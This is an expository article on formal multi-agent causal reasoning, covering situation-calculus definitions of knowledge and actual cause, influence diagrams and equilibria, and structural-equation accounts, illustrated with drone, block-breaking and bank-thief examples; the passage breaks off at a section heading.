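# Multi-agent causal reasoning: how agents infer each other's knowledge and goals

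## What it takes to reason about another agent's mind

Multi-agent causal reasoning is the study of how one agent can work out what another knows, believes or wants, how the other came to be in that state, and what it would do if the state were different. These states, each directed at a proposition, are called attitudes. AI logicians have contributed formal theories of action and knowledge, game theorists have contributed models of strategic choice, and psychologists have contributed probabilistic models of how people read one another's behaviour.

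Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, works through a small example. A rescue drone has to fly from its base to a destination through either a northern or a southern waypoint, and it intends to take the northern one. The mission controller knows there is a thunderstorm over the northern waypoint, but the drone does not. After take-off, the controller tells the drone about the storm, then asks it to take the southern route. The drone flies south and reaches its destination.

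"The drone knows" means that the drone's information has ruled out certain possibilities. The same definitions apply to people, and they don't depend on whether a drone has a mind in any rich sense.

The warning seems to have caused the drone's knowledge of the storm, and according to Khan, the request caused its intention to go south. In both cases, the proposed cause is a particular event in a particular history.

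Now suppose a bystander sees only the flight and wants to infer the drone's knowledge and goals. The drone may have known about the storm. It may have been under orders and known nothing about the weather, or it may have intended to go to the southern waypoint all along. The flight path fits all three explanations, so the bystander must also assume something about which attitudes tend to produce which flights. Khan leaves this problem open and assigns it to an intention-recognition module, which the paper treats as a black box.

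Finally, what the drone would have done without the warning has no definite answer until someone decides whether to remove the request too. In Khan's rules, a drone may fly to a waypoint unless it knows of a storm there, a requested goal becomes its top priority, and no route connects the two waypoints. With neither the warning nor the request, the drone flies north into the storm. With only the request, it flies south because the requested goal outranks its old plan. With only the warning, it also flies south, because the known storm closes the northern route and only one other route exists. Khan does not run these variations, but their outcomes follow from the rules.

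### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each one, a rule that sets its value or probability from the values of its direct causes. In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a garden with three variables: whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, and whether the grass is green. The sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and not otherwise. Suppose it rains on three days in ten.

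An intervention sets a variable's value or replaces its rule from outside, leaving every other rule alone. For example, unplugging the sprinkler replaces its rule, "runs when it is not raining", with "off", but doesn't change the rules for the rain or the grass. This is usually written do(sprinkler = off). A soft intervention replaces the rule without fixing the value, as when the gardener puts the sprinkler on a timer.

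Three questions about a switched-off sprinkler now get three different answers.

- A neighbour looks over the fence and sees that the sprinkler is off. It must be raining, so the grass is green: P(green | off) = 1.
- The neighbour unplugs the sprinkler without looking at the weather. The grass is green only if it happens to rain: P(green | do(off)) = 0.3.
- The neighbour sees the sprinkler running and the grass green, and wonders whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. A running sprinkler means no rain. Keep the dry weather, turn the sprinkler off, apply the rule for grass, and the probability is 0.

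Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the theory of causal reasoning, arranged three kinds of question in a hierarchy: predictions, interventions and counterfactuals. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends this hierarchy to games. Each level requires more assumptions than the one below it. Records of how often things occur together are enough for a prediction. An intervention requires knowing which variables cause which, and a counterfactual in general also requires the deterministic rule behind each variable, with all the randomness assigned to background conditions. A counterfactual is computed by updating the probabilities of those background conditions based on what actually happened, intervening, and then working out the result.

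The storm case also requires distinguishing a general causal law from an actual cause. "Warning a drone about a storm causes it to know about the storm" is a general law. "This drone knows about the storm because of the warning it received just after take-off" is a claim of actual cause, about one event and one outcome in one history. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, call these type-level and token-level causality. Suppose the drone had already learned of the storm from another source and the controller, unaware of this, warned it anyway. The law still holds, but this warning did not cause the drone's knowledge, because the drone already knew. Definitions of actual cause for such histories use the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions and axioms specify what each action requires and changes.

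### Knowledge, and why it cannot be false

To say that a warning caused knowledge, one needs a definition of knowledge that actions can change. The one that Khan uses works by possible situations:

Know(agent, P, s) holds if and only if P is true in every situation s′ such that K(agent, s′, s).

K(agent, s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks it could be in situation s′. An agent knows whatever is true in all the situations it thinks it could be in.

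Before the warning, the drone can rule out neither a storm in the north nor clear skies there. It doesn't know whether there is a storm, because each answer is false in one of the situations it considers possible. The warning rules out the clear-sky situation, so the drone then knows there is a storm in the north. It knows from the start that the sky in the south is clear. Khan's flight rule only forbids flying into a *known* storm, so not knowing about the storm is enough for the drone to fly north.

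The definition also requires K to be reflexive, which means that K(agent, s, s) always holds. In other words, an agent never rules out the situation it is actually in. It follows that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent knows P in s, then P is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out, and s is one of those situations, so P is true in s.

Reflexivity, which means that an agent can never rule out the actual situation, is a sensible property for knowledge, but it prevents the formula from representing a mistake. Suppose the drone has a stale weather report and believes the northern sky is clear when there is actually a storm. To represent this belief with K, the northern sky would have to be clear in every situation the drone cannot rule out. The drone would then have to rule out the actual situation, which reflexivity forbids. The formula can express only that the drone doesn't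 know about the storm. An uninformed drone may well behave differently from a misinformed one, since the uninformed drone has some reason to check the weather.

Khan and Soutchanski (2019) explicitly leave belief revision out of *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* because it would complicate the framework. An agent in their system can learn new facts and can learn that the world has changed, but it never discovers that it was wrong. This is a serious gap for reasoning about people, because knowing the facts is least helpful for knowing someone's mind when that person's beliefs are false.

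*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) offers one solution, which is to represent an agent's state as a probability distribution over situations. The agent believes P when it gives P a probability at or above some threshold, whether or not P is true. It knows P when it believes P and P is true. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the drone with the stale report gives clear skies a probability of 90%. The drone then falsely believes that the skies are clear.

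The two notions of knowledge are not interchangeable. Suppose a drone assigns a 90% probability to a storm that is really there. It knows about the storm under Ying and colleagues' definition, with the same threshold, but not under Khan's, because it has not ruled out a clear sky. The probabilistic definition also counts a confident lucky guess as knowledge, which most philosophers would not. Here, "knowledge" has the stricter, possible-situations meaning unless a particular model defines it otherwise, and "belief" refers to anything that may be false.

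### Attitudes about attitudes

The controller knows that there is a storm. That is a first-order attitude, an attitude about the world. At the start of the case the controller also does not know that the drone knows about the storm, and here the missing knowledge would be second-order: an attitude about somebody else's attitude. The formula is the same one, nested:

Know(controller, Know(drone, storm), s).

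To evaluate the formula, we consider each situation that the controller cannot rule out and find every situation that the drone could not rule out if that situation were the actual one. The formula is true if there is a storm in all the situations we find for the drone.

The warning in the storm case depends on second-order ignorance. Under Khan's rules, a speaker can inform a listener of P only if the speaker knows P and does not know that the listener already knows it. The controller meets both conditions, so it can issue the warning. If the controller knew that the drone had the weather report, the rules would make the warning impossible.

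Knowledge about knowledge can be nested further. Suppose that a second drone is heading for the same destination, and the two would rather not arrive at the southern waypoint together. If the controller tells each drone about the storm on a private line, both know about it, but the first drone does not know whether the second knows, and so cannot predict where it will go. If the controller also tells each drone that the other knows, the first drone knows that the second knows, but not whether the second knows that the first knows this. If the controller instead announces the storm on an open channel, where each drone hears the announcement and can tell that the other hears it too, the storm becomes common knowledge: everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. In terms of K, a proposition is common knowledge in s when it is true in every situation reachable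 from s by any finite chain of K-steps, whichever agent each step belongs to.

A simple assumption can satisfy the infinitely many conditions for common knowledge. In the system of Khan and Soutchanski, every agent learns of every action that occurs, so any two situations linked by K share the same history of actions. The history therefore stays the same along a chain of K-steps of any length, which means it is always common knowledge. Under this assumption, nobody can act in secret. Khan, who makes the same assumption, could not model the private line because the second drone would see that the call took place.

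Agents can see another agent act without learning what the action revealed to that agent. In an example from Khan and Lespérance, a thief in a bank peeks at the PIN of a customer's card. Everyone else sees the thief peek but doesn't learn the number from it. They then know that the thief knows the PIN, though they may not know it themselves, so they can have a second-order attitude without the corresponding first-order one.

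### Influence diagrams and games

The logic described so far represents what agents know and treats their choices as events in a history. Game theory models how agents make those choices, and it is compatible with causal modelling because the two share the same graphs.

An influence diagram is a graph of one agent's decision problem. It has chance variables, which are outside the agent's control, decision variables, which the agent chooses, and utility variables, which measure how well things turn out for the agent. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is the same kind of graph, but its decisions and utilities belong to several agents.

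In a MAID of the storm case, a chance variable records whether there is a storm. The controller decides whether to warn or stay silent, and this decision has an arrow from the storm. The drone decides whether to go north or south, and this decision has an arrow from the controller's message but none from the storm. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) states the convention that a missing edge of this sort marks an agent's lack of information. Here, it shows that the drone does not observe the storm.

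An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. In the notation of Hammond and colleagues, each decision D gets a conditional distribution π(D | what the agent observes at D), and the agent's policy collects these for all its decisions. A policy is a best response if, with everyone else's policies held fixed, no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest:

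for every agent i, πⁱ maximises E[sum of agent i's utilities], given the other agents' policies π⁻ⁱ.

Suppose there is a storm one time in ten. Both agents receive 10 if the drone flies north in clear weather, 8 if it flies south, and 0 if it flies into a storm. In one equilibrium, the controller warns exactly when there is a storm, and the drone flies south exactly when it hears a warning. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, and neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In another equilibrium, the controller never warns, and the drone always flies north and would ignore a warning. The expected utility is only 9, but again neither agent can do better alone. Warning is pointless when the drone ignores warnings, and a drone that never hears one can only choose between 9 for always flying north and 8 for always flying south.

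Games often have multiple equilibria. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give a deterrence game with two pure equilibria. Either the defender is ready to retaliate and the adversary holds back, or the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. Multiple equilibria make it harder to infer what another agent knows from its actions, because the inference depends on that agent's policy, and the diagram alone does not settle which policy that is. In the first storm equilibrium, the drone can infer from silence that the north is clear, but in the second it can infer nothing from silence.

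The arrows in a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) need not all be causal, so MAIDs do not generally support interventions. Causal games are MAIDs in which every arrow is causal. A MAID also represents all the agents in one diagram with one set of probabilities. Models that allow agents to hold inconsistent beliefs relax this assumption.

### Why correlations between knowledge and action fall short

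A hypothetical safety officer has a log of drone flights on stormy days. In 60% of the flights, the drone knew about the storm and took the detour. In the rest, it did neither. The officer is considering weather radar for the whole fleet, so that every drone would know about every storm. Would they all detour?

The log is consistent with at least three explanations, and P(detour | knows) = 1 in all of them. Knowledge of a storm may make a drone turn away, in which case radar will raise detours to 100%. Or the controller may always send a warning and a request together, and the drones may obey requests but ignore the weather. Radar would then change what the drones know but not where they fly, and detours would stay at 60%. The causation might even run the other way, if 60% of the drones take the southern route for other reasons and see the storm from there. The officer needs to know P(detour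 | do(knows)), which is 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the other two. The officer can estimate it by telling randomly chosen drones about the storm without asking them to do anything.

In Khan's version of the case, the knowledge and the request are each enough to cause the detour, so deleting either one alone changed nothing. A log in which warnings and requests always came together could not show that either one is enough.

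People seem to care about this causal link when they describe each other's minds. Ying and colleagues showed 41 participants animations of a player hunting for keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each as a description. When the player walks to box 1, "the player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" is a natural description, while "the player believes that box 2 is empty" sounds irrelevant even if it is almost certainly true. The researchers measured this difference by intervening on a model of the player's mind. They calculated how likely the player would be to act differently if the belief were switched off, and how likely to act the same way if it were switched on, and adjusted both for how expected the belief was in the first place.

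Rankings based on this causal score had a correlation of 0.81 with the average human rankings. The correlation was 0.36 for rankings based on the probability that the statement was true, 0.43 for its informativeness to a listener, and 0.68 for those two combined. The comparison between 0.81 and 0.68 is reasonably fair because both models had two weights fitted to the participants' answers. The low figure for truth is less trustworthy because the researchers deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so truth was of little use in separating good descriptions from bad ones. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about how people choose among beliefs that an agent probably holds, but it provides little evidence about how they work out which beliefs those are.

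## Knowing what caused an event

A complete record of what everyone did is not always enough to determine what caused the outcome. Khan and Lespérance apply a definition of actual cause to knowledge. The definition also covers physical effects, and it is easiest to understand through one of these, such as a block breaking.

### Histories and regression

In the situation calculus, the world changes only through actions. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For example, do(drop(B1), do(quench(B1), S0)) is the history in which an agent quenched block B1 and then dropped it. Fluents are facts that can change, and each has a situation as an argument, so broken(B1, s) means that B1 is broken in s.

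For each action, a precondition axiom states when the action is possible, written Poss(a, s). For each fluent, a successor-state axiom states exactly when the fluent is true after an action. Khan and Lespérance's example is an agent with a single gripper that can pick up, drop and quench blocks. Quenching cools a block rapidly, which makes it harder but also fragile. The agent can pick up a block if and only if it is holding nothing, it can drop a block if and only if it is holding that block, and it can quench any block at any time. The successor-state axioms are:

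- holding(b, do(a, s)) ≡ a = pickUp(b) ∨ (holding(b, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(b))
- fragile(b, do(a, s)) ≡ a = quench(b) ∨ fragile(b, s)
- broken(b, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = drop(b) ∧ fragile(b, s)) ∨ broken(b, s)

Under the third axiom, a block is broken after an action if it was already broken or if the action was to drop it while it was fragile. These axioms also determine what an action leaves unchanged, so no separate axiom is needed to state that quenching B2 doesn't repair B1.

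Regression rewrites a question about a later situation as a question about an earlier one. To find out whether B1 is broken after a drop, put drop(B1) in place of a in the third axiom and simplify:

broken(B1, do(drop(B1), s)) becomes fragile(B1, s) ∨ broken(B1, s).

The new question is about s, the situation before the drop. Each further round removes an action, until the question is only about S0.

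### Primary and indirect causes

*Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) uses this machinery to define actual causes. The definition covers achievement causes, which are the actions that brought about an effect that was false at the start of a history and true at the end. To find them, one starts with the action that turned the effect from false to true for good. One then uses regression to work out what had to be true beforehand for that action to be possible and to have that effect, finds the action that made this condition true, and continues backwards.

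Khan and Lespérance split the idea into two definitions. They number the actions in a history from time 0, so two drops of the same block count as different events.

Action a at time t is the **primary cause** of φ in situation s if and only if φ was false just before a and true in every situation from just after a up to s.

**Actual cause.** Action a at time t is a cause of φ in s if it is the primary cause of φ in s. It is also a cause if some other action a′ is the primary cause of φ in s and, in the situation just before a′, a at time t is a cause of the condition

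Poss(a′) ∧ After(a′, φ),

which means that a′ is possible and φ would hold after it. Nothing else is a cause. An action that qualifies only through the second rule is an indirect cause.

Batusov and Soutchanski's original definition is a procedure that someone carries out on the logic's formulas from outside the logic. In Khan and Lespérance's version, "a at time t is a cause of φ" is a formula of the logic, so it can appear inside Know. Both versions leave out actions that protect an effect after it has come about. Batusov and Soutchanski treat these actions separately as maintenance causes.

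### Why the block broke

The agent starts out holding B1, and no block is fragile or broken. It then performs five actions:

| Time | Action | Agent holds B1 afterwards | B1 fragile | B1 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start) | yes | no | no |
| 0 | drop B1 | no | no | no |
| 1 | quench B1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | quench B2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | pick up B1 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | drop B1 | no | yes | yes |

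The search for the causes of broken(B1) works backwards.

1. B1 became broken with the drop at time 4, so that drop is the primary cause.
2. For the drop to be possible and to leave B1 broken, the agent had to be holding B1, and B1 had to be fragile or already broken. This became true when the agent picked up B1 at time 3, so the pick-up is a cause.
3. For the pick-up to be possible and to lead to that condition, the gripper had to be empty, and B1 had to be fragile or already broken. The gripper was empty after time 0, but B1 became fragile only when the agent quenched it at time 1. Quenching B1 is therefore a cause.
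4. Quenching B1 makes it fragile whatever its state before, so the only remaining requirement is an empty gripper. The drop at time 0 emptied it, so the first drop is a cause.
5. For the first drop to be possible and to empty the gripper, the agent had to be holding B1 and nothing else. This was true at the start, so no action brought it about and the search ends.

The four causes are the two drops of B1, the quenching of B1 and the pick-up. Quenching B2 is not a cause because it never turns one of these conditions from false to true. The relevant condition at time 2 is the one in step 3, that the gripper is empty and B1 is fragile or broken. This condition held both before and after the agent quenched B2.

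The first drop counts as a cause, even though it did B1 no harm, because the agent needed an empty gripper to pick B1 up again. But if the agent had not dropped B1 at time 0, it would have kept holding B1, quenched it, been unable to pick it up, and still broken it with the last drop. Under this definition, whether an action is a cause depends on how the effect came about in the actual history, so an action can be a cause without having been necessary.

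### Knowing every action but not the cause

Now suppose the agent does not know whether B1 was fragile at the start. It still knows that at the start it was holding B1 and no block was broken. It also knows which five actions it performed and that B1 is now broken.

This could have happened in two ways. If B1 was sturdy at the start, the causes are the four above. If B1 was already fragile, the first drop broke it and is the whole cause. B1 stayed broken, so at time 4 the agent dropped a broken block.

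Khan and Lespérance define knowledge of a cause by putting the causal formula into the definition of knowledge from the storm case:

Know(Causes(a, t, φ), s) holds if and only if Causes(a, t, φ, s′) is true in every situation s′ such that K(s′, s).

The agent knows that an action was a cause if the action was a cause in every situation the agent considers possible. The first drop is a cause either way, so the agent knows that it was a cause. The agent also knows that quenching B2 was not a cause, but does not know whether quenching B1, picking it up or dropping it the second time was.

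A colleague who watched the same five actions, but knew from the start that B1 was sturdy, would know all four causes. Two agents who saw the same events can therefore differ in what they know about the cause. To predict whether the colleague will conclude that the quenching was a cause, the agent has to know what the colleague knew about the block beforehand.

The agent can sometimes identify the causes by running a test. Testing whether B1 is fragile now would be useless, because the agent has quenched it, so it is fragile whether or not it was at the start. Khan and Lespérance suppose that the agent knows a block was fragile at the start if and only if it was made of glass. Quenching doesn't change what a block is made of, so the agent can still test for glass after the breakage. It finds that B1 is not glass, which rules out every situation in which B1 was fragile at the start. The agent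 now knows all four causes and that quenching B2 was not one of them.

They also prove a general condition under which a yes-or-no test reveals the causes of an effect. The condition is that the effect has the same causes in the actual situation as in every situation that the agent considers possible and in which the test would give its actual result. After the test, the agent then knows whether each action was a cause. It keeps this knowledge for as long as it continues to know that the effect holds. If the effect ceases and something brings it about again, at least some of the causes will be different.

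The same definitions apply when the effect is that an agent learns something. Later work extends the logic to cover effects in which an agent forms an intention.

### Actions with unpredictable outcomes

So far, an agent that knew the initial situation and the actions could work out everything that followed. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv drop this assumption in *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025). Each ordinary action has an extra argument e, the environment's reaction, which the agent neither controls nor observes. When the agent performs move(i, j), the action that occurs is move(i, j, e) for some e.

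The rule for updating knowledge changes accordingly. After an ordinary action A with reaction e,

K(s*, do(A(e), s)) ≡ ∃s′, e′. K(s′, s) ∧ Poss(A(e′), s′) ∧ s* = do(A(e′), s′).

The situations that the agent considers possible after the action are the ones it considered possible before, each extended with the action and every reaction that could have occurred there.

In their example, a robot moves along a line of four locations, I0 to I3. Moving to a risky location may make the robot vulnerable to interference, and once vulnerable it stays that way. The robot knows that exactly one of I1 and I2 is risky, but not that it is I2. The robot sends a message from I0 at time 0, then moves to I1 at time 1, I2 at time 2 and I3 at time 3. The move to I2 makes it vulnerable.

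At the start, the robot knows that it is not vulnerable. After its first move it no longer knows this, even though I1 was safe and nothing happened to the robot, because it cannot rule out that I1 was the risky location and that the move made it vulnerable. This could not happen in the deterministic version, where an agent that knows a fact keeps knowing it until an action makes the fact false. When outcomes are unpredictable, an agent is only guaranteed to keep its knowledge of a fact if the fact would stay true after the action under every possible reaction.

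By the time it reaches I3, the robot considers four situations possible:

| Risky location | What happened there | Vulnerable at the end | Causes of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2 | became vulnerable (the actual case) | yes | moves to I1 and I2 |
| I2 | nothing | no | none |
| I1 | became vulnerable | yes | move to I1 |
| I1 | nothing | no | none |

In the actual case, the move to I2 is the primary cause. The move to I1 is an indirect cause because the robot could reach I2 only from I1.

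The robot knows that neither the message nor the last move made it vulnerable. It also knows that if it is vulnerable, the move to I1 was a cause. A test then shows that it is vulnerable, which leaves the first and third rows. The move to I1 is a cause in both, so the robot now knows it was a cause. It does not know whether the move made it vulnerable directly or only brought it within reach of I2. A second test shows that I2 is risky, which leaves only the actual case, so the robot now knows both causes.

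*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), a companion paper by the same authors, analyses an observer who knows the initial situation, the agent's actions and the final effect, but not the reactions. An action "certainly causes" the effect if it is a cause in every possible course of events that ends with the effect, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause in at least one. When I1 and I2 are both risky, the move to I1 certainly causes the vulnerability. The move to I2 only possibly causes it, because the robot may already have been vulnerable when it got there.

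### What the regression theorem gives

Answering these questions by listing every course of events soon becomes impractical. Twenty actions with two possible reactions each give more than a million. Regression offers another way, because a question about causes after one more action reduces to a question about causes before it. Suppose the last action was a. For b at time t to be a cause of φ afterwards, φ must be true after a, and one of the following must hold:

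- b *is* that last action, performed at time t, and φ was false before it.
- φ was already true before a, and b was a cause of it then.
- φ was false before a, and b was a cause of the condition that a is possible and φ holds after it.

Knowledge reduces in a similar way. An agent knows φ after an ordinary action if and only if it knew beforehand that φ would hold after the action under every possible reaction. For a sensing action, there is a separate condition for each possible test result.

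Using these reductions, Khan and colleagues prove that a statement about causes, or about an agent's knowledge of causes, follows from the full theory exactly when its regressed form follows from the axioms about the initial situation and the axioms that distinguish different actions. This is useful because first-order logic is enough after regression, while the definition of actual cause quantifies over relations and so requires second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure.

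The theorem requires a complete, action-by-action history, so it doesn't help an observer who missed some of the actions. First-order questions can also be undecidable. According to the companion paper, Batusov and Soutchanski's deterministic definition has been implemented in Prolog, but extending the implementation to unpredictable outcomes would probably take some effort.

### The dispute with structural equations

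Much of the work on actual causation in AI instead uses structural equations, which are causal models whose rules are all deterministic. The best-known definition in this tradition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

The analysis starts from the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails under preemption, where one event causes an effect before a competing event can. Suppose block B1 was fragile from the start, so the first drop broke it. Without that drop, the last drop would have broken it instead. Under the but-for test, the first drop was therefore not a cause, although it plainly broke the block.

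Halpern and Pearl's reply is to hold part of the actual history fixed while asking what would have happened. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, give the latest version of the definition. X = x is an actual cause of φ when:

1. X = x and φ both actually hold.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set of other variables W, such that φ becomes false if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values.
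3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

To apply this to the fragile block, we add a variable for whether the last drop breaks B1. Its actual value is "no" because B1 was already broken. If we hold it at "no" and remove the first drop, B1 stays whole, so the first drop is a cause.

The verdict depends on including that variable. A simpler model might have a single equation, under which B1 ends up broken if either drop occurs. With nothing useful to hold fixed, the definition gives the two drops together as the cause, and each drop as only part of it. Liu and Belle give the example of a robot whose goal is to be holding at least one of two objects, C and D, and which picks up C and then D. They find that a modeller can get the intuitive answer, that picking up C achieved the goal, by adding variables for which pick-up achieved it. But they complain that these variables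 seem to build the answer into the model.

Batusov and Soutchanski raise two objections along these lines. The first is that there is no objective criterion for which alternative possibilities to consider, as the competing versions of Halpern and Pearl's own definition show. The second is that structural equations are propositional, so they cannot directly state an effect such as "some block is broken" without listing the blocks. The situation calculus treats it like any other effect. It also records the order of events in the history. When B1 is fragile from the start, the first drop makes "B1 is broken" true and the last drop changes nothing, so the preempted drop is not counted as a cause, and no extra variable is needed to exclude it.

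The modeller's choices still matter. In the original block example, the first drop was a cause only because the agent could not pick up a block while holding one. If we change that axiom so that the agent can always pick up a block, as in Liu and Belle's version of the blocks world, step 3 no longer requires an empty gripper and the first drop is no longer a cause. This dependence seems less troubling to me than the other kind, since we can check how many blocks a gripper holds without first deciding what caused the breakage. Batusov and Soutchanski claim only that faithful modelling can mitigate the disagreements.

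The expressiveness objection also has a possible reply in a proposal by Halpern and Rafael Pass, cited by Liu and Belle, which would extend the Halpern-Pearl definition to any framework with a suitable notion of counterfactuals. If the proposal works, the limitation comes from the equations rather than the definition of cause.

A different objection to Batusov and Soutchanski's own account is that it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Khan and Soutchanski answered this in 2020 with a definition based on counterfactuals and, according to Khan and Lespérance, proved it equivalent to the original. Liu and Belle consider that definition too complex and propose a simpler one. They define the cause as the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions: the effect holds from the end of the stretch onwards, and it does not come about if we delete the stretch and skip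 any later actions that the deletion makes impossible.

This simpler definition can include extra actions in the cause. When the robot picks up C and then D, the cause includes both pick-ups, because either would have been enough. In the original block example, B1 is not broken until the fifth action, so the definition returns all five, including the quenching of B2. Liu and Belle prove that their cause always contains every action in Batusov and Soutchanski's chain, but it can contain many more. They do not claim that their account is strictly better than the others. The recursive definition looks more useful for explaining why something happened, since it can discard an irrelevant action that came before the effect.

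### Probabilities over causes

Hana Chockler and colleagues (2015) took another approach to uncertainty about causes in a paper on responsibility in legal cases. As Khan and Lespérance describe it, the framework represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of causal settings that could be the actual one, each with a probability.

Suppose the agent in the block example thinks there is a 30% probability that B1 was fragile at the start. Then the probability of being a cause is 100% for the first drop, 70% for quenching B1, and 0% for quenching B2. Khan and Lespérance's logic can express only that the agent does not know whether quenching B1 was a cause, and the result would be the same if the probability were 99.9%. Someone who has to assign blame would usually want to know the probability.

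Khan and colleagues object that Chockler's framework inherits the limited expressiveness of structural equations, treats events as deterministic, and has no formal model of how actions change the world and agents' knowledge. The last point seems the most important for reasoning about other agents. Updating a probability after a glass test doesn't require a model of actions, but the situation calculus also represents the test as an action with its own preconditions, so an agent can plan to perform the test or try to stop another agent from performing it.

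Neither Khan and Lespérance nor the 2025 extension covers belief, so an agent in these systems can be unsure what broke the block but cannot be convinced of the wrong cause. Adding probabilities makes this error possible. For example, an agent that thinks B1 was 95% likely to have been fragile at the start will blame the first drop alone, even though B1 was sturdy.

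## What caused another agent to know something

In Khan and Lespérance's logic, an agent coming to know something is an effect in the same sense as a block breaking. The formula φ in Causes(a, t, φ, s) may contain the operator Know, and the rest of the definition of actual cause is unchanged. Such an effect is called an epistemic effect.

### The thief and the PIN

Khan and Lespérance illustrate this with the thief who peeks at a customer's PIN. The customer is already at the bank with the card, and the thief, who has no money and does not know the PIN, performs seven actions:

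| Time | Thief's action | Cause of knowing the PIN? | Cause of having $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes to the bank | yes | yes |
| 1 | joins the queue | no | no |
| 2 | peeks at the PIN | yes | yes |
| 3 | leaves the queue | no | no |
| 4 | steals the card | no | yes |
| 5 | drinks a coffee | no | no |
| 6 | withdraws $500 | no | yes |

The peek is the primary cause of the thief's knowledge. It is a sensing action, so it removes from the thief's K every situation in which the PIN differs from the one the thief saw. The thief can peek only when at the same bank as the cardholder, so going to the bank is an indirect cause.

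The withdrawal of the money has a longer chain of causes. It requires having the card and knowing the PIN, so the search for causes goes back through the theft of the card to the peek at the PIN. Peeking changes nothing physical, but it is still a cause of a physical effect because the withdrawal depends on knowing the PIN. Leaving the queue is not part of this chain, since it only made the coffee possible.

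Khan and Lespérance prove that the thief knows all of these causes. If a guard sees everything but thinks the thief may have known the PIN all along, then after the peek the guard knows that the thief knows the PIN, but not that the peek caused this. In some of the situations the guard considers possible, the thief knew the PIN from the start, so no action caused that knowledge. Knowing what caused someone's knowledge therefore requires knowing that they once lacked it.

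### The conditions for telling someone

Telling involves at least two agents, and each has its own K. With → for "implies", the nested formula from the storm case expands to:

Know(controller, Know(drone, storm), s) ≡ ∀s′. K(controller, s′, s) → (∀s″. K(drone, s″, s′) → storm(s″))

Each further Know adds another K-step to the chain. Khan's rule for informing, which made the warning depend on second-order ignorance, already needs two steps:

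Poss(inform(speaker, hearer, P), s) ≡ Know(speaker, P, s) ∧ ¬Know(speaker, Know(hearer, P), s)

The rule lets a speaker inform a hearer only of something the hearer may not already know, so it excludes reminders. *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Kelly and Pearce, 2015) uses a weaker rule that requires only that the speaker know P.

A precondition does not yet determine what the hearer learns. Khan takes the effects of inform from an earlier paper with Lespérance, but Kelly and Pearce point out that if speakers are truthful and all actions are public, the standard axiom for K is enough:

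K(agent, s*, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′. K(agent, s′, s) ∧ s* = do(a, s′) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ (if the agent itself performs a, then a has the same sensing result in s and s′)

Because of the condition Poss(a, s′), an agent that sees action a rules out every situation s′ in which a would have been impossible. A warning about a storm is possible only if the speaker knows about the storm, and whatever anyone knows is true. After the warning, the drone therefore considers only stormy situations possible.

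### Tracing the drone's knowledge

Khan works out what caused the drone's intention but not what caused its knowledge. The answer follows from the definitions, and it is more interesting if the controller must first find out about the storm. Suppose neither agent knows about the storm at the start, and the controller can check a radar at any time. The controller checks it at time 0, the drone takes off at time 1, and the controller warns the drone at time 2.

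1. The drone sees the controller check the radar but does not see the result, so it doesn't know about the storm until the warning. The warning is the primary cause.
2. For the warning to be possible, the controller had to know about the storm and not know that the drone knew. Nothing more was necessary, since a possible warning always informs the drone.
3. The controller learned about the storm from the radar. It also did not know that the drone knew, because the drone was in fact ignorant and nobody can know a falsehood. The condition in step 2 therefore became true at time 0, and the radar check is an indirect cause.
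4. The radar check was possible from the start, so the search ends. The take-off is not a cause.

In Khan's own version the controller knows about the storm from the beginning, and the warning is the only cause.

### How the controller knows that the drone knows

Khan's precondition guarantees that the second-order effect, Know(controller, Know(drone, storm)), is false just before the warning. Whether it is true just afterwards depends on the axiom for K.

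Under the public axiom, the controller knows that the drone knows about the storm, because in every situation the controller now considers possible, the drone saw the warning and concluded that there was a storm. The warning is therefore the primary cause of the controller's second-order knowledge too, and the radar check is again an indirect cause. The same argument applies at every further level, so one warning makes the storm common knowledge.

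But the public axiom doesn't fit Khan's full example, in which the controller warns a second drone two steps after warning the first. Under it, the second drone would have overheard the first warning. The controller would know this, and so could not warn the second drone. The example needs an axiom that keeps the content of a message from bystanders. Kelly and Pearce provide one, under which everyone observes that the speaker informed the hearer, but only those two observe what the speaker said. The controller still learns that the first drone knows about the storm, because the hearer always receives the content.

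Suppose the radio may be broken and the controller can't tell. The controller then considers it possible that the drone didn't hear the storm warning it sent, so even if the drone did hear it, the controller doesn't know that the drone knows about the storm. If the drone replies that it knows, and the reply arrives, the controller gains this second-order knowledge. The reply is the primary cause of that knowledge, and the warning is an indirect cause because it gave the drone the knowledge that the reply required.

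### What the two assumptions exclude

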